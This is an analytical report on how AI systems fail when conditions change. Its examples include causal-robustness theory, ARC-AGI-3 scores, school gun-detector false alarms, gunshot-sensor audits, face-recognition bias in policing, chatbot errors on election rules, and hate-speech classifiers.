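In a hypothetical set of training images, every barracks has both a perimeter fence and rows of parked trucks. One model learns to look for the fence and another for the trucks, and each scores 97%. In a region where schools have fences but no rows of parked trucks, the first model will label schools as barracks and the second will not. A buyer cannot tell from the score which model they have, and testing on more images from the original region would not help, because the fence and trucks appear together in those too.

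Underspecification is a different problem from poor or mismatched training data. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* notes that a model's behavior in use can remain inconsistent even after developers have dealt with such known problems, and can vary from one training run to the next. This matters for frequently updated software because a retrained model may match its predecessor's test score but rely on the fence instead of the trucks.

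This is compatible with the straight-line relation that Miller and colleagues found, because better models can do better on average in new conditions even if models with equal ordinary scores differ widely there. A buyer who has only the ordinary score knows, at best, roughly how models with that score perform on average in new conditions, and not how far this particular model is above or below that average. The remedy is to choose stress tests that match the intended use, so someone has to think of cases like the fenced schools in advance.

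### Causal models and robustness

The model that looked for fences had learned a correlation that held in one region. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent cannot perform well under a wide enough range of changes in conditions by learning correlations alone. It must have learned a causal model of its environment, meaning a model of which things influence which others and how strongly.

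Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor has to judge the patients' risks immediately, without making random decisions to find out what happens. To do this well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

The proof infers unknown quantities from the agent's choices. Suppose someone tells the agent that shift A has occurred with probability q, and otherwise shift B has. Under A, treating the patient is better than waiting by an unknown amount x. Under B, it is worse by a known amount, say 1. A perfect agent treats when qx is greater than 1 − q, so if it switches from waiting to treating at q = 0.8, x must be 0.25. With enough such choices, Richens and Everitt can reconstruct the whole causal model. If the agent is slightly worse than perfect, the reconstruction has an error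 that grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- The agent does nearly as well as possible under every local change to every relevant variable, and under random mixtures of such changes.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. This does not weaken the conclusion, since coping with an unknown change is harder.
- Different conditions sometimes call for different decisions.
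- The agent's decision does not affect the events that determine how good the decision was. Labelling an image fits this, but sending police to a school does not.

Richens and Everitt expect the last assumption can be dropped. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up that, according to its title, extends the result to "mediation", where decisions do affect the outcome.

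No school camera or chatbot is known to meet the first condition, so the theorem cannot certify one. It is more useful for showing that a system that has not learned how the relevant facts influence each other will do badly under some changes, however good its scores are now. The theorem also limits what more data can achieve, because images and labels from one setting do not in general reveal which causes which, no matter how many there are. Data from a second setting, where something has changed, can reveal this.

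Some evidence suggests that ordinary training can produce models of this kind. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment on a network that was trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. When the experimenters altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training data. But Othello's rules never change, and the game is much simpler to model than a town at war.

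### Predicting a system from its past behavior

Even if a system has a causal model, an outside observer may not know which one. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) considered an observer who has unlimited data on a system's decisions and their results in one environment and wants to predict its decisions in another. They made three assumptions that favor the observer: the system always picks the best option according to its internal causal model, its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the original environment, and the observer knows what the system is trying to maximize.

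Suppose the system then learns that part of its environment has changed, but not how. Bellot and colleagues proved that in this case the observer cannot rule out any decision the system might make, whatever the record contains. Two systems can behave identically in the old environment and make opposite choices in the new one.

They illustrate the underlying problem with a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects the disease. The table shows the share of patients who end up healthy according to two possible internal models, calculated from their equations.

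| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on a second drug that fixes blood pressure, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

Both models perfectly fit every combination of treatment, blood pressure and outcome in the original data. A system using the first model would give the new patients treatment B, while one using the second would give them treatment A. Collecting more data on the original patients would never distinguish between the models.

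In this example the observer knows exactly what has changed, which is sometimes enough to rule out a decision. In the simplest version of their result, the observer can rule out A if two shares add up to more than 1. One is the share of patients on B who had the new blood pressure and became healthy. The other is the share of patients on A who had the new blood pressure but did not become healthy. Neither share can exceed the frequency of that blood pressure in the old data, so the observer can rule out nothing if the new condition held in half of past cases or fewer, as in this example, where it held in 40%.

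Observations from several environments and data on the new population narrow the possibilities, but they may still not be enough. When Bellot and colleagues moved the medical system to older patients, 90% of whom had high blood pressure, compared with 40% of the original patients, their method again could not rule out either treatment.

These are worst-case results. A decision may be unlikely even if an observer cannot rule it out, and engineers usually know something about how a system works besides its behavior. Still, a system's record alone cannot establish that it will *never* do something in new conditions. That claim also requires an assumption about the system's internals or about how conditions will change. This favors the bounded-use view over relying on past performance alone.

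### Learning unfamiliar games

The best evidence for optimism comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize launched in March 2026, well after most of this theory was written. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 squares, and the player gets no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, which object they move and what counts as winning (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026). *Schema* (2026) reports that there are 25 public games, 55 that the organizers use to test models, and 55 for a competition. The last two groups are not available for general research, so memorized solutions are an unlikely explanation for high scores.

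The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), sets out the scoring. For each level a system finishes, the organizers divide the number of actions a good first-time human player needed by the number the system needed, and square the result. A system that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1% on that level. At launch, people could solve every game, and the leading models scored under 1%.

| 2026 | System | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
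|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | under 1% | |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal (2026) reports the 100% in *ARC Prize 2026*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave the November scores on the standard setup. A model that finished every level but took 12 actions where the human took 10 would score about 69%, so a score of 70% doesn't necessarily mean that a model fails 30% of the levels. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of levels. It worked out the games' rules, wrote them down as compact logical statements and planned with them, which looks much like building the causal models that Richens and Everitt had in mind.

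Small systems can do this too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that runs offline on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Its developers did not train it on the test games. It tests a guess about the rules with a short series of actions, then records in a file which rules it has confirmed and which guesses it has ruled out.

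The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that these two changes tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. Much of the apparent inability to adapt was a fault in the software around the model. A public agency that tests a model in one setup and installs it in another has therefore not tested the system it will use.

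Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of language models, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model looked "pretty impressive". He said multiple reports suggested a genuine advance, but skeptics had not had an early look at it. He added that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and that he expected problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The games share a format, and by September developers had had six months to practice on the public ones, so the models faced new rules in each test game but already knew the kind of problem. Even so, a rise from under 1% to over 70% in eight months is strong evidence that current models can learn unfamiliar rules quickly when they are free to experiment.

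### One attempt and no feedback

Every action in an ARC-AGI-3 game produces a result on the screen, so the player is in effect collecting right answers from the new conditions, which an operator needs in order to learn about λ. The player can also still win after making mistakes, though two wasted actions on a ten-action level reduce the credit for that level by 31%. The score depends on the total number of actions, so it doesn't show how often the first action was right.

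In many public uses, a system has to be right the first time. Once a detector's alert has sent armed police into a school, a second attempt can't undo that. A program that suggests military targets may never get data on what the buildings were, so it may have nothing to learn from even after many strikes. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore only weak evidence of how well a system would perform in such cases.

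They are better evidence about tasks in which a system can gather information before anything irreversible happens. A voting chatbot can ask which county the user lives in, and a targeting program could look up a building in a register of schools. In such tasks, the system must notice that a fact is missing and find it. Mukundan and colleagues observe that a system can do well on medical cases that supply all the relevant findings even if it can't decide what to ask when they are absent.

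In a 2026 study by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios, some with a chatbot's help and others with whatever they would normally use. The people with chatbots identified the relevant conditions less accurately than the others, although the same models did well when tested alone. Users left out information, the models misread some of what they received, and users did not always follow good advice. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the models' results on complete cases did not predict how they would do with real users, even though a conversation allows unlimited follow-up questions.

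A tester can check for this skill by reversing Qiu's comparison. The tester deletes the decisive fact from a case the system gets right, then records whether the system asks for that fact, declines to answer or guesses.

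## Detecting weapons, gunshots and faces in schools and policing

A gun detector on a school camera can only raise an alert or not, so whoever receives the alert has to find out any missing facts. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on October 20, 2025, the responsible staff decided within two minutes that there was no gun, but armed police still came.

### The Kenwood alert

The district uses software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, which searches video from existing security cameras for objects that resemble firearms. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that Omnilert's own monitoring staff review anything that scores above a threshold before passing it to the school district. The district's safety staff then confirm or cancel the alert, and only a confirmed alert is supposed to bring the police. Principals get the same messages, but only "for awareness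 purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), which gives this timeline:

- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issues the alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two district safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours.
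- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrives, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon.

Taki Allen, 16, had been eating Doritos while he waited for a ride home from football practice when police drew their guns on him, handcuffed him and searched him. Allen and three other students sued in November 2026, alleging that officers forced all four to their knees and handcuffed them.

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated why the principal had acted on a canceled alert. The Baltimore Banner reported that the principal had opened a link in a text message, paused the video and zoomed in on the student's hand. Investigators found that doing this on a phone could cause someone to miss the cancellation text, which the principal noticed only after police had cleared the grounds. The district said it had trained its principals in person, but it had no attendance logs, so the investigators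 could not verify this.

Omnilert conceded that the alert was a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed, and the superintendent said it "did what it was supposed to do" (both reported in Government Technology). The reasoning is that the software should report anything suspicious and leave people to check it. The district's reviewers quickly resolved the alert, which partly supports this view, but Omnilert's own staff had already looked at the image and forwarded it. If human review is part of the product, the product failed in both the software's detection and the staff's review.

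The detector itself made one wrong classification, with 90% confidence according to the lawsuit. The inspector general found that the bag alone had not triggered it. Allen's hand was near his hip, at a slight angle, with something sticking out past his fingers. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* reported that Omnilert blamed the lighting, the bag's color and "the way it was being held".

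The failures after 7:06 were mostly organizational. The principal went to the school's officer instead of the safety office, and the precinct sent armed officers to a threat that a police representative had already dismissed. Responsibility for the easily overlooked text message is harder to assign, because Omnilert built the notification system and the district chose to text people who had no role in the decision. The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of texts. SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* reports earlier comments by a security official in a neighboring district that uses the same software. He said his program had had no false alarm of that severity and credited its practice of sending alerts to trained security staff rather than principals. This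 is one official's account of his own program, but it is consistent with what went wrong at Kenwood.

### How many alerts were real

The inspector general's investigation also produced some of the few public figures on how such a system performs in use. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software initially flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. If both figures describe the same period, fewer than 1 in 2,500 of the software's initial flags required notifying the police.

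The students' lawsuit treats the second figure as a false-positive rate above 99%. Matthews points out that this overstates the rate, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that did deserve a closer look. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with a score of 90%. If the scores were true probabilities, nine in ten alerts with that score would show a gun. Either most forwarded alerts scored far lower than the Kenwood one, or the scores are not true probabilities, which often happens when a developer sets them using data with many guns.

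No comparable figure exists for missed guns, because nobody reviews the footage that the software passed over. In one known failure, on January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria, killing one student and wounding another before he killed himself. Omnilert's software was running but raised no alert. The company told Undark that he had not brandished the pistol in view of any camera running the software (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026). An injured student sued in May 2026, arguing that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting and distance. If the company's account is right, better image recognition would not have helped, because the gun was not visible in the footage the software analyzed.

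### The clarinet in Florida

On December 9, 2025, software from ZeroEyes flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The alert described a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon held "in the position of a shouldered rifle". ZeroEyes says its trained staff, many of them former soldiers or police officers, check every alert before it goes out. They sent this one on, and the school locked down. While an officer searched classrooms, dispatchers looked more closely at the image and said the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer found the student in the band room with a clarinet, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025).

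The student was dressed as a military character from a Christmas film for the school's themed dress-up day. WKMG obtained a police report that also mentions a tactical vest, which the school's message to parents had left out (*Why AI, and a student with a clarinet*, 2025). The costume makes the mistake much easier to understand, because a stranger who saw only that image might well have called the police too.

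Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, said "We don't think we made an error", and that it was better to send police than not. He added that school officials want an alert even if there is only "a fraction of a doubt". That policy is defensible if armed responses to harmless students do little harm compared with missed shooters, but Alaimo gave no figures for either. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network, which trains schools, said that staff who hear many false alarms may stop reacting to them, and that armed police searching a school for a shooter are dangerous in themselves.

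The human checks failed for different reasons in the two schools. At Kenwood, reviewers judged the images correctly, but the organization lost track of their answer. In Florida, the company's reviewers worked from the same kind of image as the software, and neither had information about the school's dress-up day. A school secretary who knew about it would have been better placed to judge than a veteran who is good at recognizing rifles.

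### The missing independent tests

There appear to be no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial AI weapon detectors work, in schools or anywhere else, as Undark reported in February 2026. Academic detectors do have published results. For example, the detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) found 90.2% of the weapons in 2,191 images that its developers had kept out of training, and 94.3% of its detections were correct. But about 80% of those images contained a weapon. The second figure would be much lower in a school corridor, where weapons are rare, as with the imaginary detector described earlier. *City Sentinel* (2026), which describes another surveillance system, notes that researchers have done relatively little work on unconstrained live footage.

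One buyer ran a test of its own. In August 2022 a school district in Escondido, California, had police officers walk past its cameras with guns at dawn and in daylight. The results are in EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection* (2022):

| Camera | Detections | Tester's comment |
|---|---|---|
| First parking lot camera | 0 | Missed a raised handgun well within advertised range |
| Second parking lot camera | 2 | Both came after the light improved |
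| District office entrance | 3 | Alerts came slowly |
| District office lobby | 7 | Expected many more |

The tester did not count how often a gun was in view, so the miss rate can't be calculated, and the software tested is now four years out of date. Still, the test produced useful information with little effort. It ran on a single day, and a district could repeat it with every update.

Tests that vendors pay for or publish deserve more suspicion. Evolv makes walk-through scanners that look for concealed weapons, using different technology from camera software. In 2022 it published a report on them that it called "fully independent". According to The Intercept (2023), the confidential version recorded that the scanners had missed knives and a handgun, and the public version omitted these failures. In a 2024 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission barred Evolv from making unsupported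 claims about its products. ZeroEyes has a designation from the Department of Homeland Security under the SAFETY Act, which limits the liability of sellers of anti-terrorism technology after an attack. Defense and Munitions' *ZeroEyes achieves full SAFETY Act designation* quotes someone who helped ZeroEyes obtain the designation calling it a testament to the product's "reliability and efficacy". A buyer would learn more from the test results themselves. ZeroEyes also says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but that figure is not much use without the number of misses and false alarms.

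Researchers may never be able to study whether these systems prevent shootings. *There's little evidence tech is much help stopping school shootings* (Radio Free, 2025), an article by a criminologist, argues that any one school's chance of an attack is already so low that researchers could not ethically and soundly measure a reduction. Testers can still measure detection, because they can stage as many trials as they like with guns and with harmless objects such as clarinets and bags of chips.

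### Gunshot sensors and the unconfirmed alert

Acoustic gunshot detection has a longer record. The best-known system, ShotSpotter, uses microphones on rooftops and poles. When several of them pick up a bang, software works out its location from the differences in arrival time and estimates whether it was gunfire. A human reviewer then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police.

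Two city audits examined what officers found when they arrived. Chicago's inspector general reviewed 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that police had documented evidence of a gun crime in 9.1% of cases. New York City's comptroller reported in 2024 that in the months he sampled, between 8% and 20% of alerts turned out to be confirmed shootings. For June 2023 the breakdown was:

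| Outcome | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |

An alert is "unconfirmed" when officers found no shell casings, victims, damage or witnesses. There may still have been gunfire, although critics often cite such figures as if nearly nine in ten alerts were false. Someone may have fired into the air and driven off. Revolvers keep their casings, casings are hard to find in the dark, and residents may not want to talk to the police. Chicago's auditors also warned about the quality of police records, so some evidence may be missing from the data.

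SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, replies that its system is 97% accurate. It bases this figure largely on errors that police customers report, so an alert generally counts as correct unless someone complains. But an officer who finds nothing on a dark street cannot know whether there is an error to report. Critics count these unconfirmed alerts against the system, while the company generally counts them as correct. The share of New York alerts that were right that June could be anywhere from 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, to 95%, if all of them were real, and the audit data cannot narrow that range.

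Testers could get better evidence than the street search provides by firing blanks and setting off fireworks at times unknown to the reviewers, or by comparing alerts with recordings from separate microphones. The first method would measure how well the system tells the two sounds apart, but not how common each is in a given neighborhood.

Even if every alert is real, the low confirmation rate matters in deciding whether the service is worth its price, because a city pays officers to answer calls that mostly turn up no evidence of a shooting. It also matters for safety. In January 2024, Chicago officers responding to an alert heard a bang, and one of them fired at a boy but missed. Investigators later found that the boy had been lighting fireworks. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter that September, while New York kept it.

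### Why a larger face database produces more false matches

Police use face recognition in two main ways. Live systems compare passers-by with a watch list. Retrospective search compares a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, with a gallery of stored photographs. It has led to most of the known wrongful arrests. The software converts each face into a list of numbers, scores how similar two lists are, and returns the stored faces that score above a threshold.

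Suppose the chance that two different people score above the threshold is f, and the gallery holds N people, none of whom is the suspect. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be

1 − (1 − f)^N

For small values this is roughly N × f, so a gallery ten times as large gives about ten times as many false matches. The table uses invented values of f.

| People in gallery | f = 1 in 10 million | f = 1 in 100 million (higher threshold) |
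|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 19 million | 85% | 17% |

Some faces resemble many others, so real comparisons are not independent, and some systems adjust their scores for gallery size. False alerts still rose roughly in proportion to watch list size when the National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, tested the live system that London's Metropolitan Police use. At one threshold, a watch list of 1,000 people produced about one false alert per 60,000 passers-by, and a list of 10,000 produced about one per 6,000.

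Raising the threshold reduces f but also makes the software miss more true matches. Poor images worsen this trade-off because blur, shadow or an odd angle lowers the score of a true match. Police then have to lower the threshold to find the suspect, and more strangers match as a result. Benchmarks built on posed photographs understate the problem. In 2020 William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, used US government test results to show that one leading algorithm's error rate rose from 0.1% on mugshots to 9.3% on pictures of people "in the wild". Algorithms have improved since then, although security cameras still produce poor images.

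### The test of Britain's police database

British police can compare a suspect's picture with more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the algorithm used for these searches, version 5.5 of a product by the German company Cognitec. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that, at the settings police use, the algorithm found the right person in 99% of searches if that person was in the database (Hanson (2026), in *Biometrics*).

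That figure excludes searches for people who are not in the database, where any match is an innocent person. The laboratory measured how often these searches returned a match. Quinn, of the news site Digit, reported the rates for the first three groups below, and The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) reported the separate rates for Black men and Black women.

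| Person searched for | Searches that returned a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

For every 10,000 such searches in each group, the software would return a wrong person about 4 times for white suspects and 550 times for Black suspects. These rates are for a fairly low threshold. The Home Office stresses that the bias appears only at some settings and that trained operators check every result.

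Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police leaders raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained about losing leads. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned any potential match fell from 56% to 14%. An unknown number of the missing matches would have been wrong, so the drop does not show how many correct matches police lost. That figure is needed to judge whether the complaint was justified, but nobody seems to have published it.

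In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec says that later versions of its software are more accurate and much less biased. The government has bought a different algorithm, from the French company Idemia, which the laboratory also tested. Hanson said it "can be used at settings with no statistically significant bias", which leaves open the possibility of bias at other settings. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that the earlier test of the Metropolitan Police's system also found an imbalance only when the threshold was lowered. A test that finds no significant bias therefore protects people only while the police keep to the tested setting.

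### Arrests that followed a wrong match

In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman in Manhattan. Facial recognition software had returned several possible matches for a grainy video still, and the woman then picked Williams from a set of photographs. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data placed him miles away. Prosecutors dropped the case in July.

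That summer, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, after face recognition linked her to the suspect. She spent more than five months in jail before bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

In January 2026 British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. His photo was on file because of an earlier wrongful arrest. Police said officers had made their own visual comparison after facial recognition software produced the match.

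Nobody publishes a full count of such arrests or of the searches behind them, so an error rate cannot be calculated from these cases. They suggest, though, that a second look at the face is a weak check. When software that searches millions of faces for the closest resemblance is wrong, it tends to return an innocent person who looks like the suspect. A witness or officer who then agrees that the two look alike adds little, because the software chose that person for the resemblance. Height, phone records and bank statements are much better checks because the software did not use them.

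### Intent and circumstance

None of these systems is designed to determine what a person is doing or why. A perfect gun detector would still flag a police officer's pistol. A perfect gunshot sensor would report the time and place of a shot in the same way whether it was fired in self-defense or to commit murder. A perfect face match to a shop's security video would not show whether the person was a thief or a customer. People have to supply those facts, which they can do only if the alert reaches someone who knows them or has time to find out.

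The Kenwood students are suing to stop the district from using the software until the district has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to the Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert* page on the case. The order they seek does not require a more accurate detector.

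## Election information, online speech and public services

Questions about voting usually have a definite answer, but it depends on the date and place. For example, voters need photo ID in UK Parliament elections but not in Scottish Parliament elections. According to the newsletter Anchor Change, when the think tank Demos tested chatbots on a Scottish election, their errors included a claim that voters needed ID. Other civic tasks have no definite answer. Careful people disagree about whether a post is a joke or a threat, and about which benefit claims deserve an investigation.

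### Seven chatbots on voting rules

Before the US midterms of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The firm Dewey Digital ran the test, using questions copied word for word from Google's top autocomplete searches about voting rules and the candidates in 63 close races for Congress and governor. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers. In a sample from that month, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). A smaller share, 5.9%, could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

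According to Gardner, Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer to about a third of the voting questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth. NPR published the companies' replies in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which lets programs query a model without the consumer app. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it has improved Copilot's election answers.

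Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, since a consumer app can add instructions, filters and data sources that the model alone lacks. But if the results on the web were comparable, the missing safeguards don't explain much. Timing may matter more, because the October sample may mix answers from before and after a change in Claude's source of voting information. In mid-October Anthropic announced that Claude would use official voting information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit, according to *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026), an article in The News International.

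### Rules that had changed

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June, in English and Spanish, on 20 questions for each of ten states. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voters' questions. Seven analysts graded the models' responses to these against full answers the researchers had written beforehand from official sources. In English, 71% of responses were accurate and complete, 12% were outdated or wrong, and the rest left out something a voter might need. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 89% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%.

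The researchers picked the states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the error rates are probably higher than a national average. Several of the worst questions concerned such changes:

| State | What models often answered | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Voters have five business days after Election Day to fix a mismatched signature | Five calendar days |
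| Pennsylvania | Officials can reject a mail ballot only because the envelope's date is missing or wrong | A 2025 court ruling forbids this |
| Minnesota | An absentee voter's witness must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Any US citizen aged 18 or over |

In all three states, concept shift had made an old answer wrong. Arizona's old rule set the deadline at five business days after the election, which would have been Tuesday, November 10. The new rule set it at five calendar days, which was Sunday, November 8. A voter who trusted the old rule could have been two days late.

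Every model except Gemini gave Arizona's old deadline, and none scored above 70% for the state, which suggests that the current rule was hard to find online. Scores for Ohio ranged from 30% to 83%, so the information was probably available and some models used it better than others.

Models sometimes also left out facts that they gave when asked directly. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on mail ballots, but officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When asked about this rule, the models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. Voters who don't know about the rule will ask broader questions about voting by mail. In 36 answers to such questions, the models mentioned the identification number in nine and explained the signature check in only four of those nine.

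Spanish speakers got worse answers. Only 55% were accurate and complete, mostly because the models left out more information. In Dewey Digital's test, 32% of Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Claude did poorly in both tests, but the tests share a weakness. De la Fuente and colleagues also used developer interfaces for every model except Meta's. They asked each question once, without any conversation history, but a real user's past chats may affect the answer. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports that MIT researchers studying this variation said it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

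### Why the headline error rates differ

Other tests have produced much higher figures. In 2024, experts assembled for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* judged about half of chatbot answers inaccurate, including one from Meta's Llama 2 that Californians could vote by text message. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* reported on a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots about the news.

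| Test | Date | What counted as a failure | Share of election answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof News | 2024 | Most testers rated the answer inaccurate | about 50% |
| Forum AI | May 2026 | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| The same answers | June 2026 | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
| Gardner | October 2026 | Outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |

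Models have improved a lot since 2024, but the table can't show by how much, because the questions and the definitions of failure changed too. The products also change during a test. CyberScoop reported that between two rounds of testing by the States United Democracy Center, which supports state election officials, Google's AI switched to giving only links. In *AI and Elections* (2026), the center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

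The questions people ask also change. In one week before mid-October, 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). The share was above 5% on Election Day, when a voter sent to the wrong place had only hours to correct the mistake. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds that people were much more likely to ask for help choosing in obscure contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Dewey Digital's candidate questions covered only the prominent races, which get far more press coverage.

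All six models in the June study usually rejected false claims about elections, doing so in 91% of English answers. They did best on old fraud stories that fact-checkers had already examined. Five of the six failed to refute the claim in a leading question about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. Claims like this one are harder to mark right or wrong, and the same difficulty arises constantly in judging online posts.

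### Posts that mean different things in different settings

A classifier cannot reliably judge some posts without information from outside the post. When someone shares a racist message they received in order to expose it, their post repeats every word that the classifier has learned to associate with hate. Whether a boast about violence is satire may depend on who runs the account. A reply such as "they should all go home" could refer to immigrants or to football fans, and only the earlier posts in the thread show which.

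In 2021 Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test posts. Google's Perspective and two research classifiers wrongly flagged most of the posts that quoted hateful language to condemn it. Today's language models are far more capable and should do better when the post itself makes the purpose clear, but they still need the rest of the thread when it doesn't.

Dialect can cause a different problem by corrupting the labels in the data. A word that outsiders take as an insult may be a friendly greeting among the people who use it. If outsiders label the training data, the classifier learns their misreading. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that, with classifiers trained on common Twitter datasets, tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive as other tweets. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this bias, since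 the same kind of people labelled the test data.

In a rare estimate of its own error rate, Meta said in January 2025 that one to two of every ten content removals the previous month may have been mistakes. Removals made up less than 1% of the content posted each day, so mistaken removals would be less than 0.2% of all content. Both figures are correct, so critics and defenders of the company could each cite the one that suits them. Neither figure includes the harmful posts that Meta missed.

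Meta then limited automatic enforcement mainly to severe violations. In May 2025 it reported about 50% fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States and a small rise in bullying and harassment on Facebook, the usual result of raising the threshold for enforcement.

Outside company data, the best evidence comes from random samples of real posts, because collections made for research contain far more hate than a normal day's posts. Manuel Tonneau and colleagues built such a sample, HateDay, from 240,000 tweets posted on one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. In their 2025 paper, hate speech detectors did much worse on HateDay than on academic test sets, especially in non-European languages. They often confused merely offensive posts with hateful ones. Shamsuddeen Muhammad and colleagues, who had native speakers label posts in 15 African languages,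 also found in 2025 that performance depended heavily on the language.

Sometimes a company lacks a moderation tool for a language. A 2022 review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR found that, during the previous year's fighting in Israel and Gaza, Meta had removed too much Arabic content, and had removed too little Hebrew content largely because it had no classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew.

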